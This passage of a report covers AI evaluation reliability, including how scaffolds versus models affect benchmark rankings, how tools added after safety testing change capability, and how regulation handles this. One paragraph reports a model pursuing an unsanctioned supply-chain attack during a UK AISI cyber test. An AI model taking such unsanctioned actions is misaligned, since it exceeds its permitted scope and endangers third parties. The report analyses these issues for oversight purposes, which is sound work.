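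The method treats the log-odds of success as a sum of effects: one for the task, one for the model, one for the scaffold, and one for each pairing of these. It then estimates how widely each effect varies. These estimates are the variance components. For a test that runs every model on the same tasks in the same scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t·s) ]

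Here V is a variance, t is the number of tasks, s is the number of scaffolds, and "rest" is the variation the other effects don't explain. A reliability of 1 means new tasks and scaffolds would not change the models' relative standing. The formula omits the scaffold's own effect because that effect shifts every model's score equally.

As the number of tasks grows without limit, two terms vanish and the reliability approaches

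V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/s ]

If the model variance is 1 and the interaction variance is 0.5, the limit is 1/1.5, or 0.67, with one scaffold and 1/1.125, or 0.89, with four. Adding tasks cannot raise the 0.67 limit, because it only gives a more precise measure of how well each model suits that one scaffold.

The same arithmetic shows how to divide a fixed number of runs between tasks and scaffolds. If the variance of the model-task pairing is 2 and the remaining variance is 3.3, 200 runs per model give a reliability of 0.66 when they cover 200 tasks in one scaffold, and 0.85 when they cover 50 tasks in each of four scaffolds.

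A buyer who wants a finished system needs a different calculation, one that counts the scaffold's effect and its interaction with the model as signal rather than noise, because a good match between model and scaffold is part of what the buyer is paying for.

### How reliably HAL ranks models

Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 HAL runs, which covered 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model) and 13 scaffolds. HAL ranked complete systems very reliably on all nine benchmarks, with reliability estimates from 0.935 to 0.994. The estimates for models alone ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The table shows six of the nine benchmarks.

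| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Adding tasks would help little, since the largest possible gain is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, a test of airline customer service. Model rankings are likewise least consistent across scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web and most consistent on CORE-Bench Hard.

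The figure can be low because a leaderboard contains only models of similar strength. The model variance is then small, and even a modest interaction can reorder the models. The same benchmark might reliably separate a frontier model from one released three years earlier, so a low figure doesn't mean that the models' abilities are unimportant or that the benchmark is bad.

The high figure for SciCode needs some caution, because every model solved fewer than 10% of its 65 tasks. At such low scores, log-odds magnify small differences. Solving three tasks instead of one raises a model's log-odds as much as going from 50% to 76%. Hardy and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks like this are less reliable when they analyse plain success rates rather than log-odds.

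The data on scaffolds are also thin. Each benchmark has only two or three, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The three for τ-bench Airline include one whose results Kapoor and colleagues threw out because of leaked data. In the joint analysis of all nine benchmarks, the typical size of an effect, in log-odds, was 0.78 for models (95% interval 0.52 to 1.07) and 0.79 for scaffolds (0.06 to 1.74). Hardy and colleagues therefore found about even odds that scaffolds vary more than models do, using the same leaderboard as Gundlach and colleagues. They found stronger evidence, a probability of 84%, that changing the scaffold alters which tasks a system solves more than changing the model does.

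*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a study by Ndzomga that found more stable rankings. Across 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but mostly preserved the rank order. The two results may differ because models of widely varying strength are easier to rank consistently than models of similar strength.

Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models on agent tasks from 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for all of HAL. Their estimates of the models' strength also agreed better with results from four outside benchmarks than a plain average of HAL scores did. The average agreement was 0.79 for their estimates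 and 0.46 for the plain average, where 1 means the rank orders match perfectly. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and none was conclusive by itself.

### Why the shares of variance disagree

These results may be consistent with the controlled test on SWE-Bench Pro V2, in which the scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a single run passed or failed. Even a scaffold effect that matters can account for a small share of that variance. Suppose that half the runs use a scaffold with a 50% success rate and half use one with 60%. The overall success rate is 55%, so the variance of a single result is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Each scaffold's rate is 0.05 from the average, so the difference between them contributes 0.05², or 0.0025. A ten-percentage-point advantage therefore accounts for about 1% of the variance.

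Most of the rest comes from differences between tasks and from results that no factor explains. Neither helps anyone choose between models and scaffolds, so the table leaves both out for the two decompositions. For HAL, it counts a model's or scaffold's advantage on a particular benchmark as part of its share.

| Source of variance | Dan and colleagues, all variance | Without tasks and unexplained variance | Hardy and colleagues, all variance | Without tasks, benchmarks and unexplained variance |
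|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.65% | 80% | 5.3% | 43% |
| Scaffold | 0.29% | 9% | 4.6% | 38% |
| Interaction of the two | 0.36% | 11% | 2.3% | 19% |

Only the rough proportions are comparable, because Dan and colleagues analysed passes and failures directly, while Hardy and colleagues worked in log-odds. Still, the scaffold's share in the controlled test rises from 0.3% to 9% on the same data. The interaction is slightly larger than the scaffold's own effect, which fits the finding that the scaffold affected mainly one model, Inkling.

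The remaining gap between 9% and 38% depends on what each team sampled. HAL compares specialist scaffolds with a generalist one, often on the specialists' own benchmarks, while Dan and colleagues compared three general coding scaffolds. Results vary even more across other datasets. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, the averages of nine models spanned 27.2 points, while the scaffolds' effects ranged only from −0.7 to +0.6.

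| Data | Range across models divided by range across scaffolds |
|---|---|
| *InfoOrgBench* | 21 |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 5.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench leaderboard, fitted effects | 1.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues' grid | 0.2 |

The last row comes from the experiment that deliberately combined closely matched models with a bare scaffold. Each ratio applies only to its own set of models and scaffolds, so none measures how much scaffolds matter in general.

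A scaffold's average effect can also be small when its effects in particular cases are large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how safely six models behaved in four set-ups and found that the scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variance. But the scaffold changed a DeepSeek model's result by 47.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some of the largest differences may come from the format of the questions, since the scaffold's effects were small when the format stayed the same. Liu and Han found a similar pattern in coding. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. But the ranking of the scaffolds could reverse from one model to another, so a developer who had already chosen a model would learn little from the average.

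### How far published tests lag the frontier

Leaderboards at least record which model and scaffold produced each score. Research papers often give less detail, and many test models that are already out of date. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers published since January 2022 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They found 18,574 and could read the full text of 4,766.

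For each of 12,668 papers, they compared the strongest model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when each test took place. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated this, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. If an estimate is too late, the comparison includes frontier models that the researchers could not have tested, and the gap comes out too large. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The smaller gap may also partly reflect more careful researchers, who might choose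 better models. Both figures show a lag, but 10.45 points may well overstate it.

The index rates models, so the gap doesn't include any loss from missing tools or a poor scaffold. Readers often can't judge that loss. Only 21.2% of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on. Yet by the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general, not about the models tested. A doctor who reads that "AI" failed at a diagnosis may not learn that the test used a small model without web search.

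Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such shortfalls could compound. If each of nine settings preserves 95% of a system's performance, together they preserve 63%, and at 90% each they preserve 39%. Using fractions from published comparisons, Gringras and Salahshoor arrive at about 12%. But several of those fractions mix a change of setting with a change of model. The comparison behind the scaffold fraction, 0.53, also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Multiplying the fractions assumes that each setting reduces every system's performance by the same proportion, whatever the other settings are. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real settings interact and can compensate for one another, so correcting an old score for missing tools requires rerunning the test with the tools rather than applying a standard factor.

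## Tools and access granted after testing

A developer may test a model with a few tools, decide that it is safe to release, and give it more tools later. If the new tools make the model better at something dangerous, the test results behind that decision no longer reflect what the system can do.

Suppose a developer counts a system as dangerous once it solves a share T of some set of tasks, such as breaking into test computers. The developer tests model m with affordances a₀ and finds that

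P(m, a₀) < T

The score is below the threshold, so the developer releases the model. Some months later it adds web search and a larger token budget. With these new affordances, a₁, the result is

P(m, a₁) ≥ T

The system has crossed the threshold without any change to its weights, so a regulator that watches only for newly trained models would have no reason to test it again.

### How large a safety margin would need to be

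A developer can guard against this by releasing only models that score well below the threshold, but it is hard to decide how far below. This table illustrates the difficulty with invented scores and a threshold of 50%.

| Invented model | Score when tested | Score with the new tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 56% | 18 |
| B | 44% | 47% | 3 |
| C | 24% | 53% | 29 |
| D | 30% | 39% | 9 |

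All four models pass the first test, but A and C later cross the threshold. With a margin of 12 points, the developer would release only models that score below 38%. This rule would have stopped A, but it would also have stopped B, which never becomes dangerous, and let C through. Stopping C would require a margin of 26 points, which would block all four models.

The developer could pick those margins only by knowing the later scores. Without them, a safe margin has to be at least as large as the biggest gain that any model might make:

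margin ≥ the largest value of P(m, a₁) − P(m, a₀)

Here that is 29 points, so the developer could release only models that score below 21%.

If capability and affordance were additively separable, there would be a scale on which the margin was the same for every model, and the developer could measure it once by giving the new tools to an old model. No such scale exists for the invented models, because B scores higher than C before the change and lower afterwards. Real models can also switch ranks, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did on CORE-Bench. Older models can be a poor guide even when the ranks stay the same. On UK AISI's cyber tasks, newer models gained more from larger token budgets, so a margin based on their predecessors would have been too small.

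The margin has to cover chance as well. A score of 38% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

Testing the model with every available tool would not give a reliable upper limit either. GPT-5 did worse on some web tasks with extra tools than without them, so giving a model every tool may not produce its highest score. Developers also cannot test tools that have not been written yet.

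A safety margin on test scores also does not protect against the risks of giving a system wider access. Internet access may leave a system's skill at finding security flaws unchanged, but it lets the system attack a stranger's computer.

### Deep research with and without browsing

In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web at length and writes reports. It ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further for web research. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives results for many dangerous-capability tests both with and without browsing.

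The largest differences came in capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges at three levels. Its main score was the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. OpenAI also calculated success rates for single attempts, with and without the runs in which the model had found hints or answers online, to find out how much looking up solutions had helped.

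| Level | 12 attempts, no browsing | 12 attempts, browsing | One attempt, browsing | One attempt, browsing, runs with hints removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

With the hinted runs removed, the single-attempt results with browsing were within the margin of error of those without it. OpenAI concluded that the gain came mainly from published solutions, and that browsing may not have made the model meaningfully better at hacking.

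This filter could remove too much, because the model might have solved some of those challenges without the hint. Whether looked-up answers should count depends on the threat. OpenAI points out that nobody has published a solution for breaking into a new target. But an attacker can look up a known flaw in a target, and a test without browsing leaves out that help.

Browsing did not change the risk rating of OpenAI's deep research. OpenAI rated it Medium for cybersecurity, its first such rating for any model, but the scores without browsing were already high enough for Medium. Even when looked-up answers counted, the scores stayed below the threshold for High. *We're in Deep Research* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had also rated the underlying version of o3 Medium overall before testing the added risks of browsing. In it, OpenAI also promised to publish a system card when it widened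 access to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan, so the first users had the product before the test results were public.

On other tests, browsing added little or nothing. It raised the score by 4 points on unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge and by 3 on a published set of biology questions. With or without browsing, the model scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified and 11% on a set of machine-learning competitions. The same tool therefore added between 0 and 36 points for one model, depending on the task. A developer who had set a safety margin from the software tests would have badly underestimated the gain on the hacking challenges, at least if looked-up answers count towards that gain.

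OpenAI separately limited what the agent could access. The agent could run Python, but without direct internet access. It also could not construct arbitrary web addresses, because an attacker might trick it into hiding a user's password in one. Capture-the-flag scores do not reflect either limit, and lifting either would create new risks even if every score stayed the same.

### Why OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High

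In April 2025 OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below its High threshold in all three risk categories it tracked. Three months later it launched ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family as o3, with a visual browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to users' files and other applications. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk.

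A High rating means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and rated it High as a precaution. OpenAI's earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the company reasoned that several improvements, each minor by itself, could together push a model over the threshold.

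Most of the evidence that tools caused the agent's gains comes from SecureBio, an outside group that tests AI models for biological risk. It found that the agent did about as well as o3 on tasks where finding and comparing sources helps little, and better where it helps a lot. On ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, and ten questions are too few for a precise estimate. On 350 unpublished virology questions, the agent scored no higher than earlier models.

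ChatGPT agent was also a new model with different weights, so better retrieval and further training could both have contributed to its rating. The rating also depended on OpenAI's caution, not just on the scores. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* says that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's own dangerous-capability tests. It also says that this was the first time OpenAI's case for safety relied on safeguards and not just on a lack of dangerous capabilities.

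SecureBio's tests also show that a system can change during testing. Partway through, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and code. It began to answer after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, and it scored below o3 on two sets of questions. If SecureBio had run only those two sets, it would have underestimated what the agent could do before the change.

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below High for cybersecurity. The main results came from tests without browsing, because the challenges were public and the model could have looked up the solutions. But the product customers received could always browse, so these tests measured a different system. Tests with browsing might instead have measured how well the model could find the published solutions.

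No model completed OpenAI's simulated attack on a small online shop unaided or when given a rough plan. When OpenAI supplied part of the solution code, o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent all succeeded with high accuracy, without being able to browse. An attacker who already has such code would get far more out of these models than you would expect from their unaided score.

At launch, OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent and limited the terminal's network requests mainly to downloading images and certain data sets. It wrote that it might revisit both limits. Lifting them would be another case of adding tools or access after testing, although OpenAI imposed them to stop malicious web pages from stealing data, not to keep the biology score down.

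### Assessments that depend on fixed affordances

METR's 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, explicitly relied on affordances being unchanged. METR had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to let AI systems automate AI research or survive independently of people. It concluded that the new model was a small improvement of this kind, partly because there were "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives".

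METR could check only some of this itself. It measured the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), allowing 32 million tokens per attempt. Tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. METR also tested the model in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and measured a time horizon of under an hour, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. These checks make it less likely that an existing scaffold or a larger token budget would have greatly raised the result.

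The rest of METR's assessment relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified. OpenAI stated that it had shared any internal tools known to improve performance drastically. It also stated that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight, and that OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work. Removing that oversight later would undermine the assessment without changing the model's time horizon.

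METR included a safety margin, mainly to allow for better models. It projected its trend forward on pessimistic assumptions and got a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that a model would need a horizon of at least 20 hours to pose the dangers it was considering. Because METR assumed that past trends would continue, the projection covers scaffolds and tools improving as they have before, but not a sudden large grant of access.

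In 2026, Anthropic carried out a new 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use it more broadly as an agent inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. A day is too short to test how an agent behaves over long runs with network access, so the Institute argues that developers should rely less on pre-deployment tests and more on widening access in stages, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This is an example of wider access prompting a review, not of a tool changing a risk rating.

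In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack through the software supply chain during a UK AISI cyber test with open internet access. The institute examined the attack in an October account. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute is now building controls on when agents under test can use the internet.

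### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has the most explicit rules on changes in affordances. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who can meet them by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means. The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter concerns only a small number of providers of the most advanced models.

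The chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, but its drafters recognised that the two are hard to separate. In the text that Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, providers accept that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system's architecture, its other software and the computing resources available when it runs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers have to examine a model's affordances as well as its capabilities. The Code therefore treats the two as separate sources of risk.

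Appendix 3.2 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires providers to elicit a model's performance in ways that match both its expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and inference compute among what a provider may have to adapt. A provider that expects customers to connect a model to a browser therefore can't satisfy the rule by testing it with text alone.

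The Code also requires providers to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, including after release. Examples of triggers include user access, inference compute and affordances. If those tests, monitoring or a serious incident give cause for concern, the provider has to widen its assessment or repeat it in full. Measure 7.6 separately requires an update when there are reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, for example because the model has changed materially through access to additional tools or more inference compute.

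This comes close to a rule against the problem in the invented example, but each provider defines and justifies its own trigger points. So one provider might retest whenever it adds a tool that can write to outside services, and another only when it doubles the token limit. The lighter tests also don't have to meet the elicitation standard in Appendix 3, so they could miss a gain that should have led to a full assessment.

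### American laws and company frameworks

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. Further training would often qualify, but it is much less clear whether adding a browser or raising the token budget would, since neither modifies the model in the ordinary sense.

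New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also used a training-compute threshold, but it covered some models distilled from frontier models as well. This addition addresses smaller models that inherit abilities from larger ones, but not existing models that receive new tools. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

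Developers' own frameworks use different triggers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 as the versions in force in November 2025.

OpenAI's version addressed this problem most directly. It covered significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the earlier capability report no longer reasonably applied. OpenAI still had to judge whether the report applied.

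Anthropic's version was based on progress rather than a list of product changes. It called for a full assessment when a model's test results improved as much as they would from a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The second trigger accounts for better scaffolds, but a powerful tool added in the first week could go unassessed for most of the six months.

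Google DeepMind's framework relied on early-warning tests, which raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level of capability. This gives a safety margin like the one in the invented example. The margin may be too small if the developer underestimates how much a model could gain before the next test.

### Auditing every change in affordances

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) suggests a more direct trigger. Auditors would assess the risk of each proposed change in the affordances available to a system, such as internet access, a new tool, release to the public, use by the developer's own staff, or publication of the weights.

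Apollo divides the work between two kinds of audit. A deployment audit checks whether the developer is about to give a system too much access, for example by connecting it to a payment service. A security audit checks whether the system could get too much access without the developer intending it, through a leak, a theft or a poorly secured sandbox. A performance test can inform either audit but can't replace it, because a flaw in the sandbox doesn't affect a benchmark score until the system exploits it.

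The proposal fits the evidence on interactions well, because if a tool's effect differs by model, someone has to look at the particular pair of model and tool. It also accounts for a model's wider reach, which compute thresholds and benchmark scores both miss.

Developers change prompts, tools and limits constantly, so an auditor who had to approve each change would either stop most product work or begin to approve changes without looking. A workable rule would have to sort changes by their likely effect. A tool that reads the weather could pass without review, while write access to other people's accounts, unrestricted network access or a token budget a hundred times larger would need review. Such a rule would reduce the risk, but it would still miss tools that look harmless individually and turn out to be dangerous in combination.

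Apollo acknowledges that audits can create false confidence and that behavioural tests can't guarantee safety. It also argues that auditors' recommendations need a regulator's backing, because developers can otherwise ignore them.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Many rules apply to models based on the computation used to train them. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶. A regulator can apply such a threshold before anybody has tested the model, but the figure doesn't account for the tools or tokens the model later receives.

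Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that inference compute weakens these thresholds. In one of his examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. It stays below both thresholds, although the larger model would exceed them.

The example depends on how much training compute a given increase in inference compute can replace. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference is equivalent to three to ten times more training. At the bottom of that range, 10,000 times more inference is equivalent to only about 80 times more training. The model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but just below California's. Ord also notes that gains often level off, so a factor of 10,000 may not be achievable for every task.

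*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the 2026 ICML conference, makes a similar case and describes three problems. A model below the compute threshold can match frontier models when it reasons for longer. A test at one token budget can't show what the same model can do with a larger one. And outsiders often can't see a model's reasoning, or can't trust that the visible reasoning explains the answer.

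The main example of the first problem is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 but took only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a third of the European threshold. The threshold can therefore miss a strong model. The example doesn't show that inference compute alone made R1 strong, because DeepSeek had also trained it to reason.

Caparelli Piochi's hypothetical example for agents is closer to the mechanism described at the start of this section. A cybersecurity agent runs on a model that scores below the danger thresholds by itself and at a standard budget. Its operator then adds code execution and web search so it can try out attacks and look up newly disclosed flaws. The example includes no scores, but the deep research results suggest that how much these tools helped would depend heavily on whether the flaws were already public.

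Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each call, and run dangerous-capability tests at that budget. *The Inference Gap* also calls for logs of the model's reasoning in regulated uses. Ord considers a lower compute threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference, but warns that it would make a simple rule less clear. He also considers regulating by tested capability, assuming a generous inference budget. He thinks the AI Act would allow this and SB 53 would not.

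Neither proposal would abolish compute thresholds. As Ord points out, models with more training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with a lot of training. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter worry instead that the European threshold will be too broad. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they explain that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and doubt that the 10²⁵ threshold will remain suitable. They also want providers to have a quick way to contest the presumption that a model above it poses systemic risk. A training-compute threshold can therefore cover too many ordinary models and still miss a smaller one with a large inference budget.

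### What extra inference costs

Cost limits how widely anyone can use this route. If each task needs 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. That would make it expensive to automate millions of jobs. Ord suggests that the first systems to match human workers in this way might cost more than the workers, which would give governments some time to respond.

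The argument is less reassuring about misuse, because someone who wants help with one attack needs good performance on only a handful of tasks and can spend heavily on each. Ord accepts this exception and mentions chemical and biological weapons. Some useful budgets are also inexpensive. UK AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each.

At $10 a run, a frontier developer would pay $20,000 to test a model with ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, which is little for such a company. If each run used 100 times as many tokens at the same price per token, the test would cost $2 million, and the developer would have to repeat at least part of it for each important set of tools. Testing at the largest token budget a customer can buy is feasible now for many tasks, but it becomes much harder as those budgets grow.

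### Who can see the change

A rule that requires a new test after a change works only if someone responsible knows about the change. A developer knows when it adds a tool to its own product. When a customer connects a tool to a model through the developer's servers, the developer receives the tool's description with each request but may not know what the tool can do. For example, a tool described as "update record" could change a shopping list or a hospital's prescriptions.

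Outsiders know much less about what developers do internally. According to Ord, the AI Act's compute threshold triggers oversight only when a provider places a model on the European market, so a company could improve its best internal systems without anyone outside knowing. He argues that companies should have to disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans to improve them. These disclosures could reasonably include the tools and permissions that internal agents have, since METR had to rely on OpenAI's own account of them.

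Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can keep track of the tools and access it is given. Anyone with enough hardware can add tools, remove token limits and run the model for as long as they like. Caparelli Piochi accepts that a declared maximum budget means little for open-weight models, and suggests that developers disclose the relevant information in the documentation released with the weights. Monitoring large data centres would not solve the problem either, because, as Ord notes, inference can run across many smaller sites. Any assessment of later tools and budgets therefore has to take place before release, with a margin for affordances that the developer can neither see nor withdraw.
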